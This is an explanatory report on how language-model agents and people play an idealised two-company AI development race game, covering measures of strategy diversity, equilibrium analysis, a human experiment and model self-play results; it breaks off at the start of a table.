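# Strategy diversity and extreme policies of language-model agents in competitive games

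## What an extreme strategy is, and how strategy diversity is measured

Strategy diversity is the degree to which players in the same situation choose their actions by different rules. An agent here is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) that receives a description of a situation, chooses an action, and sees the result before choosing again. When firms let such agents set prices, place bids or take risks against a rival, the outcome depends on both how well each agent plays and whether they all play alike.

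One example is an idealised race to develop AI, in which two players, each in the role of a company, choose in every round between Safe development, which is slower, and Unsafe development, which is faster but raises the chance that the winner loses everything. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 340 people play this race to the end. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to language models. At each level of risk, people were spread from hardly ever choosing Unsafe to almost always choosing it, while each model's rate of choosing Unsafe varied comparatively little. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, chose Unsafe in 17% of its decisions, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in 83%, and people in 56% on average. Pham and colleagues describe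 their findings as exploratory and limited to the models, prompts and settings they tested.

### Basic terms

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The race provides simple examples of most of its basic terms.

- A game consists of players, the actions open to them, and a rule that turns everyone's actions into results. In the race, two companies choose Safe or Unsafe at the same moment, for at least five rounds.
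- A payoff is the number a player receives for a combination of actions. Two companies that both choose Safe get 1 point each for the round, and two that both choose Unsafe get 2 each. If only one chooses Unsafe, it gets 2.4 and the other 0.6.
- A policy, or strategy, is a full rule that says what a player does after every possible history of the game. "Start with Safe, then copy the rival's last move" is a policy.
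- A trajectory is the recorded sequence of one player's actions and positions in one play of the game. A copying player who meets a constantly Unsafe rival plays Safe once and Unsafe from then on, and stays half a step behind throughout.
- Self-play is a game in which all players are copies of the same model, for example GPT-5-nano against GPT-5-nano.
- A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own. In a single round of the race, with no prize and no setback, both companies choosing Unsafe is an equilibrium, because Unsafe pays more whatever the rival does.
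- A mixed strategy is a policy that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin; one wins if the sides match, the other if they differ. In equilibrium each shows heads half the time.

Experimenters observe trajectories and must infer policies from them. The trajectory in the list fits both the copying policy and "Safe once, then Unsafe for ever" equally well. The two policies would choose different moves only if the rival switched from Unsafe to Safe.

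### Extreme play and uniform play

An extreme policy almost always takes one action, or switches completely from one action to the other when a condition changes. "Always choose Unsafe" is one example. Pham and colleagues observed another in Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, which chose Unsafe in almost every decision when the maximum risk of a setback was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%.

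Extremeness is a property of a single policy, while diversity is a property of a group of policies. A population of extreme agents can therefore be very diverse, and moderate agents can all be the same. Suppose there are two large populations. In population A, every agent chooses Unsafe with probability one half in each round. In population B, half the agents always choose Unsafe and the other half never do. Both populations have an average Unsafe rate of 50%. In A, no agent is extreme, and the variance between the agents' underlying rates is zero. In B, every agent is extreme, and the variance is 0.25, the highest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1. People who study delegation worry about a third case, in which every agent always chooses Unsafe, so the population is both extreme and uniform.

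### Three levels at which diversity can be lacking

Strategy diversity can be measured at three levels. The lowest is one checkpoint (one specific released version of a model) playing the same game repeatedly. Within-model diversity is low if its trajectories hardly differ between runs. The next level compares checkpoints, and between-model diversity is low if models from different companies share a typical policy. The highest level covers all the agents active in a market.

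*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined the two lower levels in written text instead of games. It had 25 models answer open-ended questions 50 times each, and then looked at groups of the 50 most similar answers. On average, the answers in a group came from about eight models. If each model's answers resembled only one another, all 50 would have come from a single model.

Diversity at the market level also depends on which models firms choose. If one checkpoint always chooses Unsafe and another never does, between-model diversity is as large as it can be, but the market has no diversity if every firm buys the Unsafe one. A market in which many firms rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike, is a monoculture. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated how a population might move toward a monoculture. Each of 512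 simulated users had one of three models and an instruction to be either selfish or collective-minded, and users tended to copy others who had earned more. In one game, played in groups of 64, a group avoided a disaster only if at least half its members contributed. By the end, an average of 80% of users had the same one of the six combinations of model and instruction.

The race data measure human and model spread at different levels. Each person raced once, so the human spread is between individuals, while each model's spread is between 60 reruns of one checkpoint. This is the right comparison for someone considering replacing many different people with copies of one model, but it doesn't show whether one person who raced 60 times would vary more than a model does.

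### Action rates and their distribution

The simplest measure is the mean action rate. In the race, this is the Unsafe rate, the share of decisions in which a player chose Unsafe. It cannot distinguish population A from population B, and it hides policies that switch between actions. For example, Claude Opus 5's average of 33% across the three risk levels looks moderate, but it comes from a switching policy rather than a moderate one.

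A plot with one rate per player separates the two populations better. Rates in population A cluster around 50%, and those in B form one spike at each end. In short games, however, chance can make a player look extreme. Over five rounds, one in sixteen agents from population A would choose the same action every time. A rate also leaves out the order of moves, so a player who chose Unsafe in rounds one, three and five has the same rate as one who chose it in the first three.

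### Entropy and the effective number of strategies

Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how evenly a population spreads over a set of categories:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of each category, and the sum runs over all categories. H is zero if everyone falls into one category, and it reaches ln n if n categories are equally common. The effective number of strategies, exp(H), is the number of equally common strategies that would give the same entropy. Four strategies with a quarter of the population each give H = ln 4 = 1.39 and an effective number of 4. If the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, then H = 0.25 + 3 × 0.23 = 0.94, and the effective number falls to about 2.6 because most of the population uses one strategy.

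Measured diversity depends on how strategies are categorized. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the formula to strategies that models wrote for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. He sorted the strategies into ten equal bins by how often they cooperated. Average scores ranged from 0.00 to 1.69, out of a maximum of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. One model's strategies scored zero, meaning that they all fell into the same bin, but they could still follow different rules. For example, a strategy that alternates between cooperating and defecting has the same cooperation rate as one that cooperates only in the first half of the game.

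Entropy can also describe actions, and then it splits into two parts. The total entropy of all actions in a population equals the average entropy of each agent's own actions plus a between-agent part, which measures how much one learns about the action from knowing which agent took it:

H(action) = average H(action of each agent) + between-agent part

An agent's identity gives no information about its move in population A, because all the agents toss the same coin, but it fully determines the move in population B. The table also includes population C and a fourth, intermediate population, D.

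| Population | Mean Unsafe rate | Variance between agents | Total entropy | Within agents | Between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: every agent Unsafe half the time | 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| B: half always Unsafe, half never | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| C: every agent always Unsafe | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: half Unsafe 25% of the time, half 75% | 50% | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

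Total entropy alone is therefore no better than the mean at distinguishing A, B and D. The split distinguishes them, but it requires repeated observations of the same agent in the same situation, which are easy to collect from a model but hard to collect from a person.

*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) distinguishes action entropy, the spread of a policy's choices in a given position, from trajectory entropy, the spread of complete games. Trajectory entropy adds up both players' action entropies over the positions they reach, so a rigid agent scores higher against an erratic opponent. Sha and colleagues therefore play every model against the same fixed set of opponents. In the race comparison, people faced other people and models faced copies of themselves, so part of the difference in their trajectories may come from the opponents.

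### Clusters, coverage and distance

Clustering methods group similar trajectories without a predefined list of strategies. Each group is an archetype, a common pattern of play. Pham and colleagues described each of 760 trajectories by 15 numbers: the player's action, the opponent's action and the gap between the two players in the race, for each of five rounds. They then ran HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups densely packed points and leaves stray points unassigned. This produced eleven archetypes and left 98 trajectories (12.9%) unassigned. Coverage is the extent to which a population's trajectories span the archetypes. People appeared in all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's trajectories fell into two.

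The count of eleven archetypes depends on the features and algorithm used. When the same researchers described 341 people by five summary features and grouped them with k-means, they settled on four archetypes. These groups overlapped, with a silhouette score between 0.24 and 0.32, where a score near 1 indicates clearly separate groups. K-means also assigns every trajectory to its nearest group, however poor the fit. From the shares they report, the effective number of archetypes is 2.8 for people and 1.05 for GPT-5-nano, which seems reasonable. For GPT-5.4-nano it is 2.9, slightly above the human value. But HDBSCAN could place only about half of that model's trajectories in any archetype, so the high value may largely reflect scattered play that k-means had to assign to a group.

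Another approach measures the distance between strategies directly. Willis and colleagues had models write strategies as computer code, and ran each one against every possible history of three opponents over seven rounds. Each strategy becomes a list of 5,461 cooperation rates, one for each history. The diversity within a set of strategies is the average distance between pairs of lists, scaled so that lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 score 1. The separation between two sets is the distance between their centres divided by the typical spread inside them.

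Pairwise distance rises with extremeness as well as with variety. A population like B, where half always cooperate and half never do, would score about 1.2, more than the random lists, even though it has only two strategies. Willis and colleagues also report the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the strategies differ. B would have a participation ratio of 1. The sets in their study scored between 0.6 and 1.5 on distance and between 2.2 and 4.9 on the participation ratio.

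Text similarity is a weaker guide to strategy. *MINDGAMES* (2026) converted models' responses in several games into numerical vectors, averaged the vectors for each model, and compared the averages. The averages were more similar across models in games with a highly structured answer format. Averaging also removes any variation within a model.

All these measures need a baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that *Artificial Hivemind* judged the similarity of answers to one prompt against a baseline of answers to unrelated prompts. They argue that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question, although some of it remains under a stricter comparison. They also dispute the paper's best-known example, a claim that metaphors about time fall into two clusters. The same problem with baselines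 arises in games. Five choices between two actions allow only 32 sequences, so even unrelated players will often produce the same one. A sample of human players is a reasonable baseline if they play the same game under the same rules and see the same information.

### Distance from an equilibrium, and when an extreme policy is correct

Comparing play with an equilibrium can show whether a policy is any good, which none of the measures so far does. Where one action is best, the distance from equilibrium is how often the player does something else. Where the equilibrium is mixed, frequencies are not enough, because a player who strictly alternates heads and tails shows each half the time but is completely predictable. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) therefore tests how models choose probabilities separately from how they carry them out. Without a randomization tool, no tested model reliably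 produced the prescribed probabilities.

Where several actions are equally good, correct play leaves room for variety. Sha and colleagues calculate how much, in variants of tic-tac-toe where the best moves are known. For a position with n legal moves, k of them optimal, a policy that picks an optimal move with probability p can have an entropy of at most

h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂ (n − k)

where h(p) is the entropy of the choice between an optimal and a suboptimal move. Suppose there are six legal moves and two are optimal. A player who never errs can still have one bit of entropy (0.69 in the units used above) by choosing evenly between the two. A player who always takes the same one is just as accurate and has none. That lost bit is a loss of diversity that accuracy did not require. If only one move were optimal, the ceiling for a perfect player would be zero, and complete rigidity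 would be correct.

The race has cases of both kinds. The winner gets a prize of 100 points, split if the players tie, and a race lasts nine rounds on average. Suppose the maximum setback risk is 10% and both players always choose Unsafe. Each collects 18 points from the rounds and 50 from the split prize, and keeps them with probability 0.9, for an expected 61.2 points. If only one player switched to Safe, that player would lose the race and get 5.4. A player who started Safe and then copied the rival would get 16.6. So "always Unsafe" is the best reply to itself among these policies, and a model that follows it is not making a mistake.

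At a maximum risk of 90%, the same pair expects only 6.8 points each. A player who loses the race faces no setback, so the copying player still gets 16.6, and "always Unsafe" is no longer an equilibrium. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple policies and found "always Unsafe" among the equilibrium strategies at maximum risks of 10% and 60%, while at 90% the only equilibrium was to start Safe and copy. Two players who do this never choose Unsafe. Equilibrium play in this reduced game is therefore extreme at every risk level, and the moderate human averages, between 56% and 64% from the second round on, are further from it than Claude Opus 5's complete switch at the lowest and highest risks.

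## The AI development race game and how people play it

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built the first version of the race as a purely mathematical model in *To regulate or not*. They had no data on how AI developers trade safety against speed, so they asked which behaviour would spread if developers copied their more successful rivals. Han later worked with Fernández Domingos to turn the model into a game that two people could play online for money.

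### The rules

In full, the rules for the two companies are as follows.

- Progress: Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps.
- Round payoff: 1.0 point each if both are Safe, 2.0 each if both are Unsafe, and otherwise 2.4 for the Unsafe company and 0.6 for the Safe one.
- Length: at least five rounds, and nine on average. After the fifth round and every later one, the race ends with probability 0.2, so neither player knows in advance which round will be the last.
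- Prize: 100 points for the company with the most steps at the end, or 50 each for a tie.
- Setback: a company that wins or ties may lose everything it earned in the race, including the prize. A company that finishes behind gets no prize and faces no setback, however often it chose Unsafe.

The probability of a setback is

cap × (number of Unsafe choices ÷ number of rounds)

The cap is the maximum risk, which is 10%, 60% or 90% and stays the same throughout a race. For example, a company that wins a ten-round race with four Unsafe choices under a 60% cap has a 24% chance of losing everything.

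The payoffs in each round come from a simple market model. The two companies share 4 points of benefit in proportion to their speed, and a Safe company loses 1 point for its safety work. A Safe company that faces an Unsafe one therefore gets 4 × 1/2.5 − 1 = 0.6 points, and its rival gets 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4.

### What pays in a nine-round race

The table shows the first player's expected points in a race of exactly nine rounds (own calculation from the rules).

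| First player | Rival | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Safe first, then copies the rival | Always Unsafe | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |

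Two players who always play Safe each get 59 points for certain, while two who always play Unsafe each get 68 if no setback occurs. Mutual Unsafe play is therefore worth more than mutual Safe play when the cap is below about 13%. At the 10% cap, individual and shared interests don't conflict, because both players gain slightly from racing. They do conflict at 60% and 90%, where both players would be much better off if neither raced.

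Even so, mutual Safe play is fragile. Against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe choice gives a player a half-step lead, which is enough to win the whole prize. It carries little risk even under the 90% cap, where it raises the player's expected result from 59 points to 99. Each further Unsafe choice adds 1.4 points but makes a setback more likely, so at the two higher caps the player does best to stop after one.

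Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, tying gives a higher payoff than losing by half a step when the cap is 10% or 60%, but a lower one when it is 90%. The two payoffs are equal at a cap of about 76%, where 68 × (1 − cap) falls to 16.6.

So neither label describes the best policy. Under the 90% cap, the best reply to an always-Safe rival is eight Safe choices and one Unsafe choice. The best reply to an always-Unsafe rival is eight Unsafe choices and one Safe choice, which means choosing Unsafe 89% of the time with no risk of a setback.

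### The evolutionary benchmark

Fernández Domingos and Han compared human play with an evolutionary model, which shows what strategies become common when successful players find imitators. The model has four strategies:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

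The simulated population has 100 players. From time to time, a player compares its average payoff with another player's. If the other's payoff is higher by d points, the player adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

The number β is the strength of selection. If the other player earns 10 points more, imitation is almost certain at β = 2, but at β = 0.01 its probability is 0.525, close to a coin toss. The second setting is the mutation rate μ, the probability that a player tries a strategy regardless of how many points it earns. Mutation keeps unsuccessful strategies in the population that strong selection would otherwise remove.

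At the main setting (β = 2 and μ = 0.02), selection is strong and mutation rare, so one strategy takes over at each cap. Pham and colleagues, who rebuilt the model, give the predicted Unsafe rates:

| Cap | Most common strategy | Predicted Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always Unsafe | 99.2% |
| 60% | Conditionally Antisocial Safe | 98.0% |
| 90% | Conditionally Safe | 1.9% |

The 98% at the middle cap comes from a strategy that starts with Unsafe and then copies the other player. When two such players meet, both play Unsafe until the race ends. Each has an expected score of 27.2 points, less than half of what mutual Safe play would give. Two Conditionally Safe players likewise copy each other's Safe moves, which explains the fall to almost zero at the highest cap.

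That last prediction depends on the short list of strategies, because Conditionally Safe is the equilibrium among those four but not in the full game. Suppose the cap is 90% and the rival is Conditionally Safe. A player could choose Safe for four rounds, Unsafe in the fifth, and Safe from then on. If the race ends after round five, that player wins the whole prize with an 18% risk of a setback. If it continues, the rival copies the Unsafe move and catches up. Over all possible race lengths, this policy earns about 61.3 points, against 59 for staying Safe (own calculation).

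Human play fits a much noisier version of the model. Fernández Domingos and Han fixed the mutation rate at 0.05 and got the best match to the human medians with very weak selection, β = 0.01. Strong selection fits worse because it produces rates close to 0% or 100%, while human averages are moderate at every cap. With weak selection and more mutation, all four strategies stay in the population, which also matches the variety in human play.

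The fit is still weak evidence about how people decide. If all four strategies were equally common, the Unsafe rate in a nine-round race would be 50% (own calculation), so a model with almost no selection already gives rates close to the human averages. Each participant also played only one race and could not imitate a more successful player. The model is more useful as a benchmark for what the payoffs favour than as a description of human learning.

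### The experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 340 completed the experiment: 97 under the 10% cap, 104 under the 60% cap and 139 under the 90% cap. Most of the others ran out of time at some stage, and 27 failed a comprehension test that allowed five attempts. The participants' mean age was 28.5, and 44% were from South Africa.

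Each player received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of £2 per hundred points, so winning the race could double the basic fee. After each round, players saw both companies' actions, points, progress and accumulated risk. The instructions used the words SAFE and UNSAFE and described a race for "technological supremacy". They also gave the average race length as ten rounds, when the correct figure is nine. The researchers noticed the mistake only after collecting the data. It is unlikely to matter much, since the races lasted 9.56 rounds on average.

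Before racing, each participant chose one of six gambles, all with two equally likely outcomes. The most cautious option gave 28 points for certain, and the riskiest gave either 2 or 70. This choice was the measure of their attitude to risk.

### The preregistered hypotheses

The researchers registered their hypotheses in May 2024, before collecting any data. They expected people to choose Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. They also expected a person's attitude to risk to predict how often they chose Unsafe, especially under the 90% cap.

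The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at the 60% cap and 56.4% at the 90% cap. The difference is tiny and in the opposite direction to the prediction. The experiment was too small to detect a very small effect, but it showed no sign of the drop from 98.0% to 1.9% in the evolutionary model.

The choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe play either (coefficient −0.045, p = 0.15), and its effect did not differ reliably between the caps. Pham and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found a correlation of −0.015 between the gamble and the Unsafe rate. The average Unsafe rate was between 49% and 62% for every choice of gamble. A simple test of risk attitude is therefore of almost no use in predicting how much risk someone will take in this race.

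The 10% cap was added later and was not in the registered plan. People chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time under this cap, significantly more often than under either higher cap (p = 0.049 for both comparisons, corrected for multiple tests). The evolutionary model predicts a change in the same direction, but a far larger one.

Some of the apparent effect of risk may come from who took part. The researchers ran the three caps on different dates, with different mixes of participants. South Africans made up 69% of the analysed group at the 10% cap, 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. The differences between the caps are no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and risk attitude.

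### Exploratory findings

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round on. They used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changes the odds of choosing Unsafe, where a positive coefficient means higher odds. These findings are exploratory because they chose the questions after seeing the first results, so the p-values are weaker evidence than those from a registered test.

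The table shows the researchers' fullest regression alongside the one they had registered to test risk attitudes. The registered regression includes most of the same variables, but they had not registered any hypotheses about those variables.

| Factor | Fullest exploratory regression | Regression registered for risk attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
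| Player is one step further ahead | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| Player chose Unsafe in the last round | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.620 (p < 0.001) |
| Player is one step further ahead, extra effect after own Unsafe move | 0.466 (p = 0.011) | 0.350 (p = 0.083) |
| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 (p < 0.1) | not included |

The clearest pattern is that players are more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival does. The coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Fernández Domingos and Han read this as a defensive reaction, since staying Safe puts a company at a disadvantage once its rival speeds up.

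The effect is less than half as large in the registered regression, which allows each pair of players its own general level of Unsafe play. Some of the apparent copying may arise because certain pairs choose Unsafe more than others, a difference the first regression doesn't separate from copying.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 applies after both players have chosen Safe, when being half a step behind raises a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 54%. After a player chooses Unsafe against a Safe rival, the sign reverses (−0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170), so players who are ahead are slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. After a player chooses Safe against an Unsafe rival and loses ground, position has almost no effect (−0.08), and most of the reaction is associated with the rival's move itself.

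Position is also hard to separate from habit, because someone who often chooses Unsafe will tend to be ahead as a result. This may be why the position coefficient is slightly positive in a simpler regression without the extra effects. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their coefficients are associations and don't isolate the effect of one round on the next.

Third, people who opened with Unsafe were more likely to choose it later (0.291, p < 0.05), but the association shrinks to 0.217 and is no longer conventionally significant once the regression includes the later course of the race. The first move may reflect what kind of player someone is, or it may provoke a reply that leads them to keep making the same choice.

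Pham and colleagues reproduced the main coefficients to within 0.002, so the results don't come from a data-processing error. They also trained a separate statistical model to predict human choices from the state of the race. The rival's last action carried 48% of the model's predictive weight, but its predictions were poor. Given one Unsafe and one Safe decision, it ranked them correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

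The researchers' loose grouping of 341 people supports the same conclusion. About half belonged to a group that started aggressively and reciprocated, and 39% to one that started cautiously. Only 5.6% were in a group the researchers associated with catching up. People seem to respond to their rivals, but much of what they do in this race remains unexplained.

### Races with more than two competitors

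Theorists disagree about whether more competitors would make a race more or less dangerous, and the experiment could not test this because each race had only two players.

In Han and colleagues' original model, imitation can lead companies to play Unsafe even when they would all do better if everyone played Safe. In two-company races where the prize is close and far outweighs the gains from any single round, this happens when the setback risk is between 33% and 78%. The upper limit rises with more companies, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one that always chooses Unsafe and wins.

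Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also conclude that risk rises with the number of firms. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

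When the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, concluded instead that the danger is lowest with one developer, highest with two, and falls with each further competitor. In this earlier model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger but can trigger a catastrophe that destroys everyone, and the risk depends only on the least careful player's choice.

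The reason is that a player gains less from being slightly more reckless when there are more players. With N equal players, a small increase in strength raises the chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. A player's loss from a catastrophe hardly shrinks as N grows, because dying is just as bad for that player when others die too.

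Polborn gives a formula for the probability of catastrophe in a simple version of the model. If winning is worth a tenth of what a player would lose in a catastrophe, and strength matters moderately (α = 3 in his notation), the probability is 6.7% with two players, 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. If strength is nearly decisive (α = 30), it rises to 42%, 32% and 21%. The formula holds only if no player values winning more than avoiding catastrophe. It also describes the safest equilibrium, and there is always another in which every player is as reckless as possible.

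Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the disagreement comes from the models' different assumptions. In his 2025 model, safety makes a firm's technology less powerful but uses no resources, while in the 2026 model a firm splits one budget between safety and speed. It is unclear which assumption is closer to real AI development, and both may apply to some extent. In both models, a catastrophe harms all the competitors, whereas a setback in the race game harms only the winner.

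If behaviour changed in larger groups, that would not show the effect of group size alone, because adding competitors also makes mutual safety less profitable. In the version of the race for three to five players, which Pham and colleagues gave to language models, the companies still share 4 points of benefit per round, however many there are. Five Safe companies therefore each get 4/5 − 1 = −0.2 points per round, whereas two would each get 1.0.

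## How frontier models play the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven models play the two-player race. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano are small OpenAI models, and Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite are from Google's faster, cheaper range. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 are larger models from Anthropic. Most of the evidence therefore comes from cheap models rather than the strongest ones available when the preprint appeared in August 2026.

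Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, ten at each cap, with no persona in the prompts. Each race produced two trajectories, for a total of 60 per model. Because the two players in a race react to each other, these trajectories are less informative than 60 independent ones would be.

### Average rates and the response to risk

Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 17% of its decisions, Claude Sonnet 5 in 22%, Claude Opus 5 in 33% and GPT-5.4-nano in 54%. People chose it in 56%, and the three Gemini models in 73% to 83%.

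The next table gives rates for whole races at each cap, for the five models whose exact figures Pham and colleagues report.

| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap | Change from lowest to highest cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% | +2.2 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% | −1.0 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% | −46.1 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% | −30.1 points |
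| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% | −21.2 points |
| People (from round two) | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% | −7.6 points |
| Evolutionary model | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% | −97.3 points |

GPT-5-nano hardly responded to the cap. GPT-5.4-nano stayed within about six points of the human average throughout, although its individual races look quite different from human ones. The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose. Gemini-3-Flash's shift was far larger than the human one, but only about half as large as in the evolutionary model.

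Pham and colleagues support these differences with a statistical test, but the test doesn't show that the models respond differently to the cap. It shows that predictions improve greatly when each model has its own response to the cap, compared with predictions that use only each model's overall level (χ² = 354.7, 10 degrees of freedom). That improvement includes the effect of adding any response to the cap at all, even one that the models share. The rates in the table are better evidence that the responses differ, though each rate is based on only ten races.

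Two of the Gemini models chose Unsafe in every decision at the 10% cap, so they had no within-model diversity there. This was reasonable against a copy, because mutual Unsafe play yields a slightly higher payoff than mutual Safe play at that cap. At the 90% cap, the same two models chose Unsafe 54% and 70% of the time. This more moderate play probably hurt their payoffs more, because mutual Unsafe play yields far less than mutual Safe play there.

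### Claude Opus 5's switch

Claude Opus 5 switched more clearly than any other model, playing Unsafe almost constantly at the 10% cap and almost never at 90%. It averaged 33% Unsafe play, so if each cap supplied a third of its races, it hardly ever chose Unsafe at 60% either. In the evolutionary model, Unsafe play stays close to 100% up to a cap of about 60% and drops sharply only above that. Claude Opus 5's play therefore matches the evolutionary model at 10% and 90% but seems to be the opposite at 60%.

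Whether this is a defect depends on the rival. When Opus 5 plays a copy of itself, both players do better than if both had made the other choice. This is true of Unsafe play at the 10% cap, Safe play at the 90% cap and, if the inference above is right, Safe play at the 60% cap.

Fernández Domingos and Han also analysed a smaller game in which each player must either always play Safe or always play Unsafe. Below a cap of about 51%, both playing Unsafe is the only equilibrium. Between 51% and 92%, both playing Safe is also an equilibrium. Opus 5's play matches an equilibrium of this smaller game at all three caps, and when there are two equilibria, it matches the one with the higher payoff for both players.

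Its policy is harder to justify against other opponents. Fernández Domingos and Han found that "always Safe" is never an equilibrium once players can also copy each other's moves, because a rival can take the whole prize with a single Unsafe move. In a nine-round race, the Safe player would get only 8.6 points (own calculation).

Opus 5 might not be so easy to exploit. It may follow the rule "start Safe, then copy", which produces the same moves as "always Safe" when the model plays itself. In self-play at the higher caps, it almost never faced an Unsafe rival, so these races can't distinguish the two rules. A firm that wanted to use Opus 5 against a competitor would need to know which rule it follows.

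### Eleven patterns of play

Pham and colleagues found eleven archetypes in 760 trajectories. The archetypes describe the order of moves as well as their frequency. In the largest, with 138 trajectories, both players open with Safe. In the next largest, with 124, both choose Unsafe in round two.

Human trajectories appeared in all eleven archetypes. GPT-5-nano had 95% of its trajectories in three archetypes made up mostly of Safe moves. All of Opus 5's trajectories fell into two archetypes, which also contained 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception among the models, as the algorithm could not assign 52% of its trajectories to any archetype, the highest share of any population.

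Pham and colleagues describe both of Opus 5's archetypes as opening with a Safe move by each player. This conflicts with the model's almost constant Unsafe play at the 10% cap, because a player who opens with Safe can choose Unsafe in at most 80% of the first five rounds. The description of the archetypes is probably inaccurate, since their other grouping, described below, classifies a third of Opus 5's trajectories as aggressive starts.

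The human sample is also nearly six times as large as each model's, and larger samples tend to include more rare patterns. A random group of 60 people would have a 95% chance of including an archetype that 5% of people follow, but only a 45% chance of including one that 1% follow (own calculation). Sixty people might therefore miss a few of the eleven archetypes, but sample size alone is unlikely to explain a drop to two or three.

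Extreme play also produces tight clusters because few move sequences are extreme. Only one sequence of five moves contains no Unsafe choice, while ten contain exactly two. A moderate player's trajectories can therefore vary much more than an extreme player's, even if both act at random. This fits the trajectories Pham and colleagues plotted, in which the dense archetypes lay at the mostly Safe and mostly Unsafe ends and the trajectories between them were harder to group.

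To test whether five rounds are enough to identify which population produced a trajectory, they then trained a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the moves. The tree identified the right population 38.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight equally likely populations.

The tree correctly labelled 96.7% of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's trajectories and 63.3% of GPT-5-nano's. It mislabelled another 31.7% of GPT-5-nano's as Claude Opus 5's, since both models often start with mutual Safe play. It correctly labelled 33.2% of human trajectories, the lowest share of all. Pham and colleagues attribute this to the variety of human play, which overlaps with the typical patterns of several models.

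Self-play made the models easier to identify, because the tree used both players' moves and each model always played a copy of itself. The high figure for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite therefore measures how recognisable a pair of copies is. A single copy might be harder to recognise against a mixture of opponents.

### How many human patterns each model covers

Pham and colleagues also sorted the trajectories of nine checkpoints into the four looser archetypes they had derived from 341 people. The two additional checkpoints are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. The archetypes are based on five features: a player's Unsafe rate, first move, tendency to repeat its own moves, reaction to the rival's moves, and reaction to its position in the race.

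The last column applies the effective number of strategies, exp(H), to the published shares (own calculation). It can range from 1 to 4.

| Population | Cautious starter | Aggressive starter, reciprocator | Catch-up | Persister | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
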